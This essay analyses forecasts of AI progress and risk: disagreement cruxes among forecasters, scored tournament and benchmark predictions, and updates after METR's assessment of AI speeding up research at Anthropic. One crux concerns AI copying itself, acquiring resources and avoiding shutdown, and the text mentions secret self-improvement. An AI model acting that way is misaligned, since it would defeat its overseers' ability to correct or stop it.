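Two people can learn a lot from the answer to a question without moving closer together on average. Suppose the two people in the example have the same crux in mind. They now differ by 24 points. If the crux happens, they will differ by 2.83 points, and if it doesn't, by 29.29. The expected gap is 0.2 × 2.83 + 0.8 × 29.29, which is still 24.

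This is no coincidence. Call the first person's credences a now, a₁ if the crux happens and a₀ if it doesn't, and call the second person's b, b₁ and b₀. For each person, the average of the two possible new credences equals the current one. If both give the crux the same probability c, subtracting one person's equation from the other's gives

c(a₁ − b₁) + (1 − c)(a₀ − b₀) = a − b

If the first person's estimate stays above the second's whichever way the crux resolves, the left side is the expected gap, so the expected gap equals the current one. If their order flips in one case, that case contributes a negative number to the left side. The expected gap includes the same difference as a positive number, so it is larger than the current gap. Two people who give a crux the same probability should therefore never expect it to bring them closer in percentage points. They may still converge by luck,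 as when the 24-point gap falls to 2.83.

The study's other measure, the value of discrimination, is how much a pair's disagreement should shrink, on average, once a crux resolves. A formula that reproduces the report's worked examples measures disagreement as

(a − b) × [log(a/(1 − a)) − log(b/(1 − b))]

This measure adds up how much each person's logarithmic score would improve by adopting the other's credence if the other were right. When two people give the crux different probabilities, the researchers take the geometric mean of their odds.

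Even with logarithms, two people who give the crux the same probability can't expect to disagree less, on average, after it resolves. This is because the formula is convex, so averaging two pairs of credences never produces more disagreement than the pairs have on average. For the people at 25% and 1%, expected disagreement rises by about 30%, mainly because 29.7% and 0.41% are so far apart in odds. A question that each of them finds unusually informative would count as driving them apart.

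### The best crux the participants found

The most unifying question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside a controlled setting. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. For the pair that the report uses as its example, the forecasts were:

| | Yael (concerned) | Blake (skeptic) | Gap in points |
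|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of this finding | 31.5% | 15% | |
| Catastrophe, current credence | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe, if the finding comes | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe, if it doesn't | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 |

Their combined probability for the finding is 22.2%, which makes the expected gap about 21.7 points, one point less than now. (The report gives 21.48, apparently because it applies a 5.35% reduction in the logarithmic measure to the gap in points.) That small convergence depends on the combined probability, which neither of them holds. Yael's own forecasts imply no expected change, but the combined probability is lower than Yael's, so the calculation in effect assumes that Yael is too worried about METR's results and will probably be relieved.

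Such a finding would raise the skeptics' median tenfold, to 1%, but they gave the finding only a 1% chance of occurring. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% probability can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already accounts for the full 0.1%. Someone so confident should expect most evidence to change their estimate very little.

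Popular topics did worse as cruxes. The median participant in each group would not change their forecast of catastrophe if US growth averaged at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, or if AI wrote published review articles and top-ten phone apps by itself. The groups also agreed fairly closely about some capabilities. The concerned group's median probability that AI would reach one coding milestone by 2030 was 65%, and the skeptics' was 70%. The skeptics also thought AI was more likely to solve novel mathematical problems by then, giving it a 20% chance compared with the concerned group's 10%.

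The exact rankings of the cruxes are uncertain because each group had only 11 people. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the participants, only a few questions kept their places. Answers also changed with the time people spent on them. In a quick forecast, the median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 37% if there were two deadly or costly AI incidents, the second worse than the first. In the one-hour version, the median was 17%, which was lower than the group's starting forecast.

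People may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet the most common reason they gave for lowering those estimates was greater political attention to AI. The 2023 study also considered cruxes that AI experts had proposed in a separate Institute project to find good questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) draws 75 questions from interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters.

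### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups were much closer when the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider range of bad outcomes. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a severe fall in human well-being, all because of AI. The median probabilities were:

| When a bad outcome first happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
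| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Much of the dispute was about timing. The median skeptic thought a bad outcome was more likely after 2200 than before, while the concerned participants expected almost all of the danger to come this century.

The two sides seemed to agree about AI progress itself. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, to "powerful AI" by 2100, meaning AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains. But two people could both say 90% by 2100 even if one had a median date of 2035 and the other 2080.

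They disagreed widely about what comes afterwards. The median forecast for when AI will replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among skeptics. Skeptics expected the last 5% of tasks to include important ones, physical skills to lag behind cognitive ones, and AI to run short of useful training data. They also put the chance that people will build powerful AI but not use it widely at 20%, compared with 4% among the concerned.

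The groups disagreed just as sharply about the economy. The concerned group's median probability that growth would exceed 15% in some year by 2070 was 43%, and the skeptical group's was 2%. The highest skeptical answer, 11.2%, was lower than the lowest concerned answer, 15%. Agreeing on a growth forecast wouldn't settle how dangerous AI is, though. Ten participants thought such growth would indicate greater risk, eight thought it would indicate lower risk because it would suggest that people can control very capable AI, and four thought it would make no difference.

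### Different views of the world

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics thought it was the claim that humans will soon die out after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humans will remain safe alongside something smarter than themselves.

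One concerned participant attributed part of the difference to where people start. Skeptics tend to list what must go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned tend to list what must go right for it to survive. Suppose there are four independent dangers, each with a 30% chance of occurring. If extinction requires all four, its chance is 0.8%. If any one is enough, it is 76%. Two people could agree on all four probabilities and still differ by about 75 percentage points on the chance of extinction, more than any two participants in the study did.

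The groups also trusted different people. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, the most informative one for the skeptics was whether the median superforecaster would come to give extinction from AI at least a 5% chance. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about the researchers said such a change would not affect their own estimates at all. One explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

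Rosenberg and colleagues noticed these patterns in participants' comments and forecasts but did not test them, and they don't know the causes. Training, personality, social pressure or a different prior could each play a part. Preferring trusted colleagues could also be a reasonable use of evidence, if people expect those colleagues to change their minds only for good reasons.

### What applies to forecasts of AI progress

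Capability questions are weak cruxes in disputes about extinction risk, but probably not in disputes about when AGI will arrive. The date of AGI depends much more directly on capabilities, while extinction also depends on the goals of AI systems, how well people control them and how hard it is to kill everyone. Learning whether AI can finish week-long software projects in 2028 should therefore change a forecast of AGI by 2035 much more than a forecast of extinction by 2100.

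In any dispute, forecasters should expect a crux to bring them closer together only if they already disagree about how it will resolve. Suppose one expert gives AGI by 2035 a 20% chance and another 60%, and both think a certain benchmark has an even chance of falling next year. They should not expect the result to narrow their 40-point gap, however each would update on it. LEAP's experts, superforecasters and members of the public were in a similar position when they agreed closely about AI's time horizon at the end of 2026 but gave very different dates for a later milestone.

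### The joint statement of November 2025

The *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams had debated each other several times before they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the views Narayanan and Kapoor share with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen. All five expect AI to matter at least as much as the internet, and think it may still fail at routine tasks in 2029. They consider the problem of aligning AI with human intentions unsolved, so they think developers can't rely on training alone to make it safe. They want companies to be more open about their systems, independent auditors to check them, and governments to get better at tracking AI. They also oppose letting AI control critical systems on its own or improve itself in secret.

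Both teams expect AI to behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, and both accept that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. They disagree about whether it will arrive soon. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* side calls its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic". That side expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, which would make current estimates of AI's limits irrelevant.

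The statement can't show that the debates changed anyone's confidence, because it is not an experiment, its authors chose which points to include, and they gave no probabilities from before and after. It does identify a much better crux than most of those in the 2023 study, because the two teams expect different answers. Suppose one side gives such a loop a 70% chance by 2035 and the other 10%, and both give AI a 90% chance of transforming the economy within a few years if the loop happens and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Their overall probabilities for that transformation would be about 65% and 14%, and the gap would disappear once they knew whether the loop had happened. In reality some of the gap would probably remain, since Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that obstacles outside the laboratory would slow AI's effects even if the loop happened.

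This crux may also take years to resolve. Since both teams expect AI to look normal until strong AGI arrives, each year of ordinary progress should lower the *AI 2027* team's confidence only a little.

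## Whose confidence the results have supported since 2022

Nobody can yet say who is right about self-improvement, but many forecasts of nearer events can be checked against what has happened since 2022. These forecasts cover test scores, unsolved mathematical problems, companies' revenue and the economy, and the results don't all support the same people.

### The tournament's first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known answers. Three asked how well AI would score on tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). A fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest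 existential risk* lists the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' probability ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Superforecasters and experts both expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. But across all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

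Climate technology shows why the experts had no overall lead. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate.

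### How strongly the AI results favor the experts

The last column of the table contains likelihood ratios. If the four results were independent, we could multiply them:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

Someone who at first thought the two groups were equally likely to have the better picture of AI progress would then favor the experts by 65 to 1, a confidence of over 98%.

However, the four results were not independent, so together they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. A language model that gets better at competition problems will usually get better at exam questions too, and the same advances in training helped with all four tests.

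To see how much this matters, suppose there are only two possibilities. If AI progress is fast, each of the four results has a 70% chance of happening, and if it is slow, each has a 5% chance. Experts give fast progress a 30% chance and superforecasters give it 7%. With these invented figures, experts would give each result a 24.5% chance and superforecasters 9.6%, almost exactly their real averages. All four results together are very unlikely if progress is slow, so their probability is close to 0.3 × 0.7⁴ for the experts and 0.07 × 0.7⁴ for the superforecasters. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.3/0.07, or about 4.3.

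In this example, the first one or two results show that progress is fast, and the others add little. The real ratio depends on how closely each group thought the questions were connected, which can't be determined from the four separate probabilities. A ratio of 4 would still be useful evidence, since it would raise a credence from 50% to 80%, but it would leave considerable doubt.

### Extending the trend

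Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The algorithms did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change algorithm, but they did not beat the trend algorithm. Knowledge and skill still helped, since educated members of the public did far worse than the participants.

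Extending a trend is harder when its speed has recently changed. The writer Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares his forecasts and other people's with the results. He explains that it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. His forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, and they were too low because progress stayed on the new one.

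Todd also misjudged the shape of the trend. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, someone who expects two more points every year will predict 10% three years later, while someone who expects the score to keep doubling will predict 32%. Benchmark scores often grow more like the doubling pattern until they approach their ceiling.

Even a forecaster who extended the trend correctly might have chosen a cautious date. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, said that simple extrapolation suggested AI would solve a range of existing scientific benchmarks by 2030. A year later, AI had nearly solved one well-known mathematics benchmark.

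### Forecasts for 2025

The tournament took place before the release of ChatGPT. Around the start of 2025, a website called AI Digest surveyed 421 people who mostly followed AI closely, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Value when the survey opened | Forecast | Result |
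|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
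| Americans who call computers or technology the top national problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted benchmark results well, with errors in both directions. Their biggest mistakes were overestimating public concern threefold and underestimating revenue by almost half. The survey's starting figure for revenue was out of date, but this explains only part of the error. If they had started from the correct $6.4 billion and assumed that revenue would triple, they would have predicted about $19 billion, but revenue actually grew 4.8-fold.

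Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The ranges for SWE-bench contained it 87% of the time, and those for revenue only 58%. Across all seven questions, about 77% of the ranges contained the answer. The students in Moore and Healy's experiment missed their target by much more. But the 906 ranges cover only seven outcomes, so they are much weaker evidence than predictions of 906 separate outcomes would be. If revenue had grown a little more slowly, dozens of the ranges that missed would have contained the answer.

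### Benchmarks in 2026

LEAP's more mainstream experts forecast FrontierMath scores less accurately. When they made their first forecasts in the summer of 2025, the best AI had solved 19% of the problems. According to Murphy and colleagues, only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of at least 90% for the end of 2030, and a quarter expected 60% or less. Todd, who joined the panel that August, predicted 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists' forecasts but lower than the AI Digest group's forecast for the end of 2025. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

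Part of the rise may have come from changes to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If those errors had made it impossible to get credit for any of the affected problems, an AI that scored 40% overall would have solved 69% of the sound ones (40/58). That assumption is extreme, but it shows how a faulty benchmark could understate what AI can do.

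Other benchmarks support the view that the panel was too cautious. Todd forecast that AI would reach 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast of experts, superforecasters and the public. AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a superforecaster who predicted even 60% by 2030 would have been among the most optimistic quarter of that group.

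The panel forecast that METR's 80% time horizon would be 3 to 3.5 hours at the end of 2026, while Todd predicted about 6 hours. The panel's forecasts also looked too low almost immediately. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted in its report.

### The Millennium Prize forecasts

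In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a prize for solving each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 only one had been solved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that in August and September 2025, LEAP's experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving another, or substantially helping to solve it, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040.

In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%, expecting a bigger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and finding something new.

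The LEAP panelists also explained their forecasts, so we can check their reasoning. Those who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving a Millennium problem, perhaps within a year and a half. Others discounted this as a corporate boast. Hassabis's date was off by only a few months, although a rival's AI was the first to solve one. Many of the skeptics argued that such problems needed deep new concepts or an entirely new kind of AI, and the results count against this argument.

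Other panelists gave low probabilities because of the question's rules. *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the Forecasting Research Institute's interview with Dan Mayland, explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so. The institute waits at least two years after a solution is published and requires that mathematicians generally accept it. Mayland therefore gave only a 2% chance by 2027, but 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040.

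Under these rules, a solution published in September 2026 can't count before September 2028, so the 2027 question will probably resolve as "no". Someone who correctly expected AI to solve a problem in 2026 but ignored the rules might have answered 50%, which would give a Brier score of 0.25. Mayland's 2% would score 0.0004. Even the 2030 question might resolve as "no", since the Institute took more than seven years to recognize the first solution. The official scores for this question will therefore depend more on whether forecasters read the rules than on how well they understood AI.

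### *AI 2027* and company leaders

The people who expected the fastest progress have also made errors. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that, on measurable predictions, overall progress had been about 65% as fast as in their own scenario. Most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule.

The pace varied a lot between measures. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score rose to only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

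By the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate of the pace of progress to 70–90% of the scenario's. At 75%, an event the scenario placed two years after publication would take two years and eight months. The group considers its forecast of public attention to AI its biggest quantitative error, and there was no sign that China had merged its AI projects as the scenario described. But revenue was well ahead of the scenario. Todd notes that the scenario put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

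Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, and the result depends on how they combine the measures. In February, averaging individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% rather than 65%. The scenario also had AGI arriving in the year its authors considered most likely, which was earlier than their median estimates, so they should have expected roughly this result, a pace below 100%.

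Company leaders were also too optimistic, though only slightly in Todd's judgment. Todd suggests that someone who read "in six months" as "in six to 18 months" would have done pretty well. By his account, the leaders were closer to the truth than AI experts, who expected progress to be slower than it was, and superforecasters and the public were even further off. Waiting up to three times as long as predicted matters much less for a six-month forecast than for a ten-year one.

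Many of the leaders' statements are too vague to score. A discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030* quotes two by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In a 2023 interview, he said a model that seems like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation "could happen in two or three years". He later wrote that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would exist "possibly by 2026 or 2027", and almost certainly by 2030. Because he wrote "possibly", he would not be proved wrong if no such country existed at the end of 2027.

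### Growth and employment

Forecasts of small early effects on the economy have held up. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while. Most other forecasters agreed, and by October 2026 AI had not had a large effect on GDP or employment.

Ordinary economic growth in 2026 is a point in economists' favor, but it doesn't show that they were right to doubt explosive growth. Even people who expect AGI to transform the economy mostly expected little change before it arrived, so that growth is evidence mainly against anyone who predicted mass unemployment or a boom by now.

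Revenue fits the skeptics' predictions less well. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that AI was becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 results mostly support this, with revenue as a possible exception. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it passed $100 billion by July. Customers clearly find AI worth paying for, though their spending is still small compared with the whole economy.

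### What a few surprises show about calibration

The four surprises among the tournament's 38 results were all about AI, and all showed faster progress than expected. This pattern matters more than the number of surprises, because even a well-calibrated forecaster should see about four of 38 results fall in the range they considered only 10% likely.

How badly the four results reflect on the forecasters depends on how correlated the results were. If they were independent, the chance of all four happening was 1 in 500 by the experts' probabilities and about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. In the example with fast and slow progress, where the results are correlated, the chances are about 1 in 14 and 1 in 60. In that case, the superforecasters would have made one sizable mistake about the speed of AI progress, and could still be well calibrated on everything else.

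A single famous result can be even weaker evidence. Suppose that in December 2024 two people each expected a constant yearly chance of AI solving a Millennium problem. The first had a median of 2054, like the surveyed researchers. The second had a median of December 2035, the date 17 forecasters gave on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), though that question required an AI to work alone and a journal to publish the proof. The first person would have given AI about a 4% chance of solving one by September 2026, and the second about 10%. The solution therefore favors the second person's forecast by only about 2.6 to 1, although their medians were almost 20 years apart.

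Cotra's forecasts for 2026 illustrate a different difficulty. In January, Cotra named five tasks that AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. Those figures imply about five successes in total. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews the forecasts as of mid-August. AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved every problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, and it could probably make a simple visual novel. It had also done mathematics good enough for a top journal, though perhaps not the writing. It was still far from being able to organize a wedding for 100 guests.

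Cotra felt AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than predicted. But about four successes by August, with more likely to follow, is close to the expected five. With only ten predictions, several of them hard to judge, it would be difficult to tell excellent calibration from moderate underconfidence about AI.

Forecasters haven't always underestimated AI. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at AI researchers' 2016 forecasts for 32 milestones and judged the forecasts "just right" overall. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analyzed 69 questions from a contest that began in 2019 and found no overall bias. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Prieto warned that some of these measures had little to do with AI progress, and most of the questions came due before or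 shortly after ChatGPT's release.

### Whether benchmark success earns trust on longer-range claims

The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped to use accuracy on short-term questions to decide whose views of the distant future to trust, but in its tournament the correlations between accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. Similarly, in the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass workers at every task by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

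People with very different AGI timelines may expect the same benchmark scores. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Erdil, who disagree less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about how much the scores mean. Even if one of them forecast the scores accurately, that would be weak evidence about which of them is right about AGI.

General forecasting skill may not carry over to AI either. Murphy and colleagues compared how accurate members of the public had been on earlier questions with their forecasts for LEAP. The less accurate people tended to predict faster progress on several questions, including the one about Millennium problems. The correlations were weak, at most 0.27, but people with worse records were, if anything, closer to what happened in mathematics.

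A good record should still raise confidence somewhat in a longer-range claim that depends on the same ability. Suppose someone forecasts that AI will transform the economy within ten years, which requires both fast AI progress and quick adoption by companies. An observer treats the two as independent and gives each a 50% chance, so the forecast has a 25% chance of being right. Benchmark results then favor fast progress by 4 to 1, raising its probability to 80%. The forecast's probability rises only to 40%, because the results don't show how quickly companies will adopt AI.

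Benchmark results may also make AI look closer to harder goals than it is. Cotra chose milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and acknowledges that such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI, since developers can train a system on anything they can define and check. Running a company or a hospital ward is much harder to test, so success at mathematics may be weaker evidence that AI can do these jobs than it seems.

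The tournament's next batch of questions resolves in 2030 and should be a better test, because those forecasts were made about eight years ahead instead of two or three. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

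## How experts updated on the same new evidence in 2026

We can learn something about why experts disagree without waiting until 2030, by comparing how much each one's views change in response to the same news.

In logarithms, Bayes' rule becomes a sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

If two experts differ only in their priors, the same evidence should multiply their odds by the same factor. If a result has a likelihood ratio of 3, it should triple their odds, moving an expert at 10% to 25% and one at 50% to 75%. If the first moves to 25% but the second moves only to 60%, the second expert's odds have risen by a factor of only 1.5, so the two must differ in something besides their priors.

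Experts may update by different amounts on the same result because they interpret it differently, or because some of them had already allowed for it. Suppose two experts both start at 25% confidence in the same claim. One hears a reliable rumor about the result, moves to 40%, and reaches 50% when the result comes out. The other hears no rumor and goes straight from 25% to 50%. On publication day the first expert's odds grow by half and the second's triple, although both interpret the evidence in the same way.

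### LEAP's repeated question

In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040, and it asked them again in April and May 2026. They divided their probability among the levels of a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 (the century), agriculture at 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at 10. The average answers of people who took part both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters, were:

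| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| US public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters halved, from 0.36 to 0.17. These figures are averages on a scale rather than probabilities of a single claim, so the test has to be adapted. Suppose that the news of those nine months was k times as probable at each level of the scale as at the level below. If a person's uncertainty follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the news should raise their average by

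σ² × ln k

People who are less sure should move further on the same evidence. With k = 1.22, someone with a standard deviation of 1 moves by 0.20, and someone with a standard deviation of 1.4 moves by 0.39. So if superforecasters' standard deviation was 1.4 times that of experts, they could have moved about twice as far while reading the news in the same way.

The two groups probably did not differ much in how uncertain they were before the update. This kind of update leaves the spread of a forecast (σ) unchanged, and in 2026 the two groups spread their probability almost identically. Experts gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, and superforecasters gave 34%, 23% and 8.5%. The comparison is rough because these averages mix each person's uncertainty with disagreement between people. More likely, the news surprised superforecasters more. That would fit the results of the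 2022 tournament, in which experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to the AI progress that followed. Superforecasters may also have moved toward the experts' published forecasts, which would be a sensible way to use evidence the experts already had.

About 74% of individuals stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. People who saw the same news and read it the same way shouldn't move in opposite directions, so different priors can't explain the 11%. But some of this movement is probably noise, since few people could exactly reproduce a set of probabilities after nine months even if their views hadn't changed.

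Superforecasters are no longer the more skeptical group on every question about AI. Their median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts. In both groups' median forecasts, the longest 80% time horizon grew from 1.5 hours in April to about 3.5 hours in December 2026, doubling roughly every seven months. After that, the experts' median implies that the horizon would take almost three years to double, reaching eight hours by the middle of 2030, while the superforecasters' median implies a doubling every 15 months. Both groups seem to have expected the trend to slow sharply, but they disagreed about how sharply. This calculation combines medians from two questions, so it may not describe any one panelist's view.

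### METR's report on Anthropic

The survey closed on May 11, before the year's most discussed evidence about the pace of AI research was published. On November 5, METR released that evidence, an assessment of how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

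Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how a small METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models for the work.

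The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. The index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR said its figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

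METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably contributed in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was allowed to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But Cotra notes that the missing material includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause, and Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders have very little to check METR's judgment against on those two points, so how far the report should change their views depends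 partly on how much they trust METR.

Anthropic's own staff had less reason to be surprised. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and Anthropic thought it was more likely too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) said it was plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

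Cotra explains that doubling the pace of AI progress takes more than twice the research labor. Progress comes from larger training runs and better methods. With training runs growing at the old rate, methods must improve 2.5 times as fast to double the total if they used to supply two thirds of progress, or three times as fast if they supplied half. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and computing power matter equally, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labor, so discovering methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and Cotra roughly estimates that researchers now need about a tenfold speed-up. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

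### The AI Futures Project's revision

The forecasters behind *AI 2027* changed their minds the most visibly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had hardly changed. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. In the group's next update, five days after METR's report, every author expected a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, to arrive in 2027. They named the report as the biggest single reason.

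Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) In August, even the most aggressive of their model's three versions, Kokotajlo's, had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

Forecasters who start far apart and end up close together can't have updated by the same amount. Suppose Lifland had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 at 15%, Kokotajlo had put it at 35%, and both now put it at 60%. Lifland's odds would have risen 8.5-fold and Kokotajlo's 2.8-fold. Since the two work together and share their models, the most likely reason is that they had disagreed about how much AI was already speeding up research, then both accepted METR's answer.

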